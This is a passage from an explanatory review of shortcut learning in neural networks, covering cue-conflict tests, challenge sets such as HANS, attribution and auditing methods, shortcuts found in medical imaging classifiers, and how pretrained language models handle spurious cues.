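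In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that the cue-conflict images favoured texture. Style transfer copied colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, which it spread across the background as well as the object. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised networks' shape bias, although the objects' shapes had not changed. Burgert and colleagues add that the human participants answered by clicking on icons of the objects' silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

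A conflict test measures a model's preference, meaning which of two cues it follows when they disagree. This differs from reliance, which is how much worse the model does without a cue. For example, a network may follow a conspicuous texture over a shape, yet recognise ordinary photographs almost as well when the texture is faint.

To measure reliance on each cue, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in about 800 photographs. They cut the photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text.

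| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. A separate test on all of ImageNet found the same order of reliance for 88% of the categories. Networks relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images.

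Their comparison of shape with texture is less reliable than it looks because the changes were not equally strong. By their own measures, a filter with almost the same settings left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. The definitions differ too, since Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a local shape. Comparing people and networks on the same altered photographs is safer. ResNet-50 with basic training lost much more accuracy than people did when local shape was disrupted, and also more when texture was reduced.

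The shape-bias score also does not measure how often a model recognises either cue, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet categories, the networks named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most answers matched neither. People also had trouble identifying the textures, and agreed much less about them than about the shapes.

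The original experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. It shows that standard ImageNet networks classify these pictures by texture rather than shape far more often than people do, but it does not establish that the networks need texture to recognise ordinary photographs.

### Other reasons for failing or passing

A model can fail a challenge set without using the suspected shortcut, as the line drawings show. In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue that a test is fair only if the training data contain enough information to support the generalisation it requires.

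Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to find out why a model fails on a challenge set. They fine-tune the model on a few examples from that set, then retest it on both the original and challenge test sets. If the model now does well on both, the original training data probably lacked examples of that kind. If neither score changes, the weakness is more likely to be in the model.

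"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" took models trained on MultiNLI and fine-tuned them on small numbers of examples from altered versions of the dataset. One version adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which reduces its word overlap with the premise without changing the right answer. After fine-tuning on 100 of these examples, the ESIM model had closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the original and altered test sets. It closed little of the gap on a version with spelling errors.

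ESIM also needed only 100 examples to close the gap on a set meant to test reasoning with numbers, but its score on the original test fell. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few. The challenge set has its own artefact, since 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labelled neutral.

Models can also be trained to pass a published challenge set. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%. They then left some templates out of training to test whether BERT had learned more than the templates. It still scored 100% on subject-object swaps it had not trained on. But when they left out entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy on those examples fell from 100% to 0%.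 BERT had trained on other passives that were all non-entailed, so it had probably learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

The added examples helped on a separate dataset of sentences that compare two things. On pairs where the overlap rule fails, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. HANS has been public since 2019, so its sentences may be in the pretraining data of newer language models, and a high score from one of them is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2019.

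Even an unseen challenge set covers only what its designers thought to test. Gardner and colleagues accept that contrast sets can reveal a wrong rule but cannot confirm that a model has learned the right one. The writers of a contrast set must choose which edits to make, though they need not name a shortcut. The designers of HANS had to suspect specific shortcuts. A model could pass HANS and still treat "nobody" or "never" as a sign of contradiction, because none of the templates tests for that shortcut.

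## Can a shortcut nobody suspected be found?

Researchers can look for shortcuts that no challenge set tests for by examining which parts of the input a model's decisions depend on, or by using software to propose patterns from the data. The evidence varies in strength. A correlation between a cue and a label shows that a shortcut would work on that data. An attribution map suggests which part of an input affected the model's output. An intervention, which changes only the cue, can show that the model uses it.

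### Attribution maps and a copyright tag

An attribution map scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the model's score for a class and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit j shares its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

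Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 1, they receive relevances of 8 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the model's output.

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used this method to compare two accurate classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. On horse pictures, a deep neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The other classifier used an older technique, Fisher vectors, and its maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag.

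The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

### Clustering many maps

Someone who checks only a few maps can easily miss a shortcut. As Delzer and Bender point out, a map may look fine just because its input lacks the cue. If a fifth of the pictures have a tag, ten random pictures will all lack it about 11% of the time. If only 1% have it, a hundred random pictures will all lack it 37% of the time.

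Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts many maps at once:

1. Compute an attribution map for each image of interest, such as every horse picture.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links similar maps in a network and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
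4. Estimate the number of groups from the network's eigenvalues, where a large jump between successive values indicates well-separated groups.
5. Have a person inspect the groups and work out what the maps in each have in common.

For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups. One focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures.

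SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network whose horse maps had looked sound. The researchers had missed it when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that SpRAy can find an unsuspected shortcut. However, SpRAy still needs a person to recognise what a group means, and it works less well on complex features and very small groups.

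### Tests with planted shortcuts

Successful cases do not show how often explanation methods fail. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set out to measure this by planting a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training images, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

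They checked each model by adding the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

When an image contained the tag, the maps for both the faulty and the sound models highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. On the dog photographs, the faulty model's maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 across four attribution methods, and the sound model's scored 0.73 to 0.81. With the simplest method, the sound model's maps scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look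 for.

They also compared the two models' maps on images without the tag, to simulate a user who does not know about it. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ. But the maps could not highlight a tag that was absent from the image, and someone auditing a model usually has no version without the shortcut to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may still detect unknown spurious correlations. Both papers could be right if the explanations contain traces of the cue that people fail to notice.

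Finally, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives median ratings from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
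|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants had no warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants had some doubt but did not reject the model. Only warned participants who saw concept activation scores rejected it. These scores measure how a model's output responds to a concept that the user defines, for instance with example pictures that contain a tag, so they can only test for a shortcut the user already suspects.

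### Why a location is not enough

An attribution map shows where a cue is, but not which property of it the classifier uses. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiling faces in pictures that all had a watermark, which was usually less transparent when the person was smiling. The maps highlight the watermark but don't show that its transparency is the cue. Similarly, if a map highlights a horse, the classifier could be using the animal's shape, its colour or the texture of its coat.

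Cues such as background texture and a colour tint can also overlap or spread across the whole image, which makes them hard to tell apart on a map. Some cues are invisible to people. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features that reveal it.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for cues like these. Suppose an auditor suspects that a classifier for fluid around the lungs uses the patient's sex, but does not know which parts of a chest X-ray reveal it. The auditor trains two more models, one to make the same diagnosis from data balanced by sex and one to predict sex. For each of the three models, OSCAR divides every image into regions, ranks them by attribution and takes each region's median rank across the dataset.

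It then computes a partial correlation, which measures how similarly the audited model (A) and the sex model (S) rank the regions after allowing for what they share with the balanced model (B):

ρ = (r_AS − r_AB r_SB) / √((1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Here r_AS is the ordinary correlation between the rankings of A and S, and r_AB and r_SB are defined the same way. If r_AS is 0.8, r_AB is 0.5 and r_SB is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76.

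Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on X-ray classifiers trained on 10,000 images, only 50 of which broke the link between sex and diagnosis. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it fell towards zero as they added more such images. The regions responsible were spread across the X-rays, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. In a similar test on hair colour and gender, the regions were concentrated in the lower part of the face.

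They also trained a simple classifier to predict sex from the diagnostic models' internal features. The classifier did almost as well with the balanced model's features as with the biased model's, even though the balanced model was much more accurate on its worst group. A model can therefore encode an attribute without relying on it for its decisions.

OSCAR's correlations are not direct evidence that a network uses a suspected shortcut either, since two models can focus on the same region for different reasons. The researchers therefore weakened a network's features in the suspected regions and strengthened them in regions linked to the task. For one hair-colour network, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shifting the same map to the wrong places left accuracy at about 21%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% in one X-ray network and fell from 34.6% to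 33.4% in the other. The intervention supports OSCAR's map much better for the localised facial cue than for the diffuse X-ray cue.

Averaging over a dataset can hide a cue that appears in only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) keep a separate map for each image and cluster the maps. One group of face pictures showed mostly blond men, and the model got nine of the group's ten most typical images wrong. Auditors can use such groups to find likely errors. But covering the suspected shortcut regions had inconsistent effects on the accuracy gap between groups. The researchers do not consider these tests conclusive, partly because covered images are unlike the training data.

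Both methods require the auditor to name an attribute and have labels for it. They can find an unknown visual cue for a suspected attribute, but not an attribute that nobody suspected.

### Describing the cue in words

A method that names the cue could help a user who doesn't already suspect one. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents such a method for sound recordings. It silences different combinations of 100-millisecond segments to find which ones affect a classifier's answer, then keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model extracts concepts that recur across 30 clips of a class. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six models produced it.

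To test the method, they trained classifiers on clips in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. In four of five such pairs, performance fell significantly on clips without the second sound, which indicates that the classifier had learned a shortcut. The method identified three of these four shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birds with wind, it produced only "continuous sound". In the fifth pair, dogs with a ticking clock, the classifier had not learned the shortcut, and the method's output correctly did not include a clock.

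The lists also contained mistakes. The audio models described a small dog's high-pitched sounds as "sneezing" and applause as an "explosion". The researchers knew which sounds they had paired, but an ordinary user would have to work out whether each unexpected concept was a shortcut or an error in the description.

### Testing proposed cues one by one

In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava describe an automated pipeline for text classifiers that ends with an intervention. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI:

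1. **Propose cues.** GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example.
2. **Check the data.** The pipeline removes faulty and duplicate patterns, then keeps those that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. This reduced 625 suggestions to a final ten.
3. **Screen the model.** The pipeline selects examples that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it suggests. It tests whether the model predicts the suggested label more often on these than on a control group without the cue.
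4. **Edit the examples.** GPT-4o removes the cue while trying to preserve the correct label. The code checks that the cue has gone, and a second language model checks the label. A cue passes if removing it lowers the model's probability for the suggested label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

The screening step uses a two-proportion test. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" for 20% of 400 non-contradictions that contain a negation, and for 8% of 2,000 control examples. The overall rate is 10%, so

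z = (0.20 − 0.08) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/400 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 7.3,

well above the 2.3 needed at the 1% level. This is still not proof that the model uses negation, because sentences with negations may differ from the others in further ways. The edits address this by comparing each example with a version of itself.

All ten cues passed the screening for both models. After the edits, nine remained for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the cues. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the cue is present with the odds when it is absent.

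| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Change in BERT's probability | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT |
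| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last cue as evidence that models do not necessarily use a strong correlation. But BERT's probability fell about as much as it did for some verified cues. They estimate that a test with only 27 examples had a 34% chance of detecting the effect, so it remains unclear whether BERT uses this cue. The fourth cue supports their point better, because removing it had almost no effect on RoBERTa.

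No cue passed in film reviews, where the candidates were mostly words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Ravuru and Srivastava explain that these words express the sentiment the model is supposed to detect. The edits also had to keep each review's sentiment, so the remaining text could still support the same answer. The result shows that the model did not depend on the removed words alone, but it may still use them.

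The pipeline can find only patterns that fit into a short piece of code, which excludes most differences of topic or style. Its edits can also change an example's correct label, as six of 100 did in a manual check. The pipeline often removes several cues from an example at once, so the measured change may overstate the effect of any one cue.

A cue can have a clear effect on a model's predictions without being spurious. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the pipeline to toxic online comments, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect for BERT. Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, but a moderator might reasonably want a model to take insults into account.

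## What have shortcuts done in medical AI?

The best-documented shortcuts outside benchmarks are in medical imaging. Hospitals differ in equipment, routines and patients, and these differences leave traces in the images. A classifier can therefore learn to predict a diagnosis from where or how staff took an image, instead of from signs of disease.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept the Indiana images to test the networks on hospitals that had supplied no training data. In all, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

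A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana (0.5 is chance). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images from the two hospitals. This ranking can't distinguish between images from the same hospital, and the network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

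A separate network recognised the hospital in more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. The metal token that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side helped to identify the hospital, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own. To test whether pneumonia classifiers used the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

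| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Internal AUC | External AUC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals are equal, the internal and external scores nearly match. The more accurately the hospital predicts the diagnosis, the higher the internal score, but the Indiana score does not rise with it. It is less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana, because the Indiana data include only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. The original network, trained on both hospitals, did at least as well there as the networks trained on a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The clearest harm was that the internal score greatly overstated how well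 the network would perform elsewhere.

A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

### One source for the sick, another for the healthy

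Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different places, so a model could predict the label from any difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from an NIH collection of 112,120. They also built a second dataset, from hospitals in the Spanish region of Valencia, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts.

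DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other. The networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. Simpler networks had the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling does not explain it.

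Attribution maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left/right markers and the image edges. The researchers confirmed the markers' role by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network evidently had other cues. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. The swaps are strong evidence about two images, and the maps suggest that the markers mattered in many more.

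An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. In the Valencia data, 58% of the positive X-rays and 5% of the negative ones were front-to-back views, which are common for sicker patients. Networks can recognise this view, and a patient's sex, at new hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that part of even the external score may come from shortcuts.

Better curation removes some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each respond to one type of cue. These networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. However, one of those three was from Valencia, and DeGrave and colleagues had found other shortcuts after combining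 positive images from Valencia with negative images from a separate collection.

### Traces of earlier medical decisions

Some cues exist because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a drain to let it out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

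The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Untreated cases can be fatal, so the overall score was most misleading about the patients who most need a diagnosis. Labelling the drains revealed this without an external test, which might have missed it. Zech and colleagues point out that a model using such a cue may generalise well, because hospitals everywhere treat the condition in the same way, and still be of little use in an emergency department.

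Untreated collapses may be smaller and harder to see, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds experimental evidence that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women when the data had their natural mix of drains. Balancing the data by drain reduced the difference until it was no longer significant.

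Dermatologists mark suspicious moles with violet ink, often before removing them. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe on images of 130 lesions with and without the ink. The ink reduced specificity, the share of harmless moles that the classifier correctly cleared, from 84% to 46%. Cropping out the ink raised specificity to 97%. Because the lesions were the same, the ink must have caused the extra false alarms. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) attributes them to higher melanoma scores.

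### Knees that reveal a taste for beer

Shortcuts can also produce false medical discoveries. In 2024, Hill and colleagues trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The commentary *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) describes the accuracy for beans as moderate. Nobody thinks that avoiding beans changes how a knee looks on an X-ray. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks relied on cues such as the clinic and its X-ray equipment, which presumably differ between groups of patients with different diets.

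The researchers tried to remove these cues, with little success. When they prevented a network from learning one, it learned another that it had previously ignored. A network could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. If the target had been a plausible disease instead of a food, readers could have mistaken the same accuracy for a new finding.

Recent studies also suggest that chest X-ray models use shortcuts. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered parts of medical images and found that networks could still classify chest X-rays from regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. The same test found nothing suspicious in glaucoma classifiers, but any shortcuts they use may lie inside the part of the eye that a doctor would examine. *RoentMod* (2026) used a generative model to add a single abnormality to normal X-rays, and existing classifiers then gave higher probabilities for other abnormalities as well.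 Some of this increase could be reasonable, since one condition can make another more likely, but the images contained no direct sign of the other conditions unless the edit added one by accident.

### Shortcut testing

A network can encode a patient's age or sex without using it to make a diagnosis. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute and check whether its fairness changes too. For age, the method works as follows:

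1. **Build a family of models.** Each model has a shared network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. During training, multiply the age output's effect on the shared network by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the network encode age more strongly, and a negative one removes information about age. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and five random seeds, which gave 125 models.
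2. **Measure the encoding.** Freeze each network and train a simple predictor of age on its internal features. A small error means strong encoding. For chest X-rays, the error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for always guessing the average.
3. **Measure unfairness.** Estimate how the rates of correct detections and false alarms change with age. Each estimate is a logistic regression, and the average size of their two slopes is called the separation, s. Over Δa years, performance changes by a factor of about e^(sΔa), so a separation of 0.02 means about 22% per decade.
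4. **Correlate the two.** If models that encode age less are consistently fairer, the original model was probably using age as a shortcut.

The table shows results for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and acne. A negative correlation means that models with larger errors in predicting age were fairer.

| Condition and training data | Average age difference between patients with and without it | Correlation | p-value |
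|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced by age | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, original data | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The method detected the shortcut that the researchers had strengthened and found none in the balanced data. Measuring the encoding is not enough, because among effusion models that predicted age about equally well, performance changed by 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data and by 1.6% after training on the balanced data. In a separate test on enlarged hearts, models that encoded race more strongly were less fair, and some fairer models were just as accurate as the original.

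Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not explain the acne model's unfairness, although the model's performance differed by up to 53% per decade of age. This conclusion is weakly supported, because the correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counts as a shortcut for effusion. The test shows whether a relationship is statistically detectable but does not measure how much harm it does. It also requires demographic labels and enough patients in each group.

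### When is a cue legitimate?

Age is a risk factor for many diseases, so a model that ignores it may be less accurate. Similarly, Brown and colleagues note that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. They accept a model's use of such attributes if it considerably improves performance, and call it a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without that improvement. This leaves the user to decide how much improvement is enough. Even when relying on sex helps most patients, it can lead a model to miss breast cancer in a man.

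DeGrave, interviewed by the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, says that inferring COVID-19 from age is "not wrong per se", but objects that a doctor would not expect it. A doctor expects an X-ray model's score to reflect what is in the lungs, and already knows the patient's age. Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 10 on average and three times as high in old people. For an old patient, the doctor should start from odds of 3 to 10, a probability of 23%. If the model raises its score only because it has detected the patient's age, a doctor who takes the score as new evidence will count age twice, tripling the odds again to 9 to 10, a probability of 47%.

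The hospital is a similar case. A patient at Mount Sinai was more likely to have a pneumonia label than one at the NIH, and a system serving both could reasonably take that into account. But knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor decide which of two Mount Sinai patients is ill, and a pneumonia rate learned there may be wrong in Indiana. Part of the difference came from the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images, which counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

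A chest drain could be a good cue for a program that searches an archive for past cases of pneumothorax, but it is useless for a program that alerts doctors to new cases, because doctors insert the drain after the diagnosis. Whether a cue is legitimate therefore depends on whether it will be present when the model is used, still predict the disease there, and give the doctor new information.

These conditions can change between hospitals, and so can the effect of removing a cue. In 2024, Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied this with six chest X-ray datasets from around the world, as well as images of skin and eyes. Correcting for demographic shortcuts made models fairer on data like their training data while keeping them accurate. But the models that best balanced fairness and accuracy at the original hospital were often not the best elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information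 tended to stay fairer in new places. Brown and colleagues found that encoding is a poor measure of shortcut use, but weak encoding may still be a sensible criterion when developers have to choose a model without data from the hospital that will use it.

### Failed tests and harmed patients

All these studies tested models on stored or edited images, and none recorded harm to a patient. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test. Several hospitals installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. The melanoma classifier was closer to clinical use because it was approved as a medical device. Its false alarms could have led to unnecessary operations, but Winkler and colleagues did not measure patient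 outcomes.

Few studies look for harm from shortcuts, so the lack of recorded harm is weak reassurance. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine, of which only 7% gave details of the systems' errors. Without those details, nobody can check whether the errors are concentrated in patients for whom a shortcut fails. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) warns that the risk grows as hospitals adopt large pretrained models, because a shortcut in one model can carry over to many diagnostic tools built on it.

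## Have larger pretrained models outgrown shortcuts?

Language models have become much better at avoiding some of the shortcuts that BERT followed in 2019, but they still learn new ones. Good evidence, including the results on extractability, suggests that pretraining makes the intended features easier to use, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that pretrained models still rely on shortcuts.

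### A few hundred conflict examples

Pretrained models do better on HANS than models trained from scratch. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues traced this improvement to a small number of conflict examples in the fine-tuning data in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. Separately, they fine-tuned versions on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and tested those on PAWS. Many PAWS pairs share all their words but differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

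| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, not pretrained | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Without pretraining, BERT did no better than guessing on HANS. The larger RoBERTa scored 77.1%. Half of the HANS pairs are entailed, so it must have got at least 54% of the conflict examples right. Pretraining made little difference on PAWS, where every model scored below 50%.

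Of MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples, 727 are non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues counted fewer, presumably with a stricter criterion.) To test whether these examples mattered, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed examples, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models performed close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably helped too.

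The models also improved most where the training data had the most conflict examples. About 85% of the 727 examples contradict the lexical overlap rule, and the rest contradict the subsequence or constituent rule. The smaller RoBERTa scored 88.5% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but 63.9% on the subsequence part. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalise from a few conflict examples, but does not help it handle patterns missing from the fine-tuning data.

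The number of conflict examples a model needs depends on how hard those examples are. QQP contains 247 pairs like those in PAWS, evidently too few. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and the two sentences in a pair differ in subtler ways. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to about 90% after nearly 12,000 examples.

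Conflict examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the in-distribution score stops improving would miss most of this gain. Tu and colleagues do not explain why these models generalise from the conflict examples when the Waterbirds network seems to have memorised its own.

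### Shortcuts in prompts

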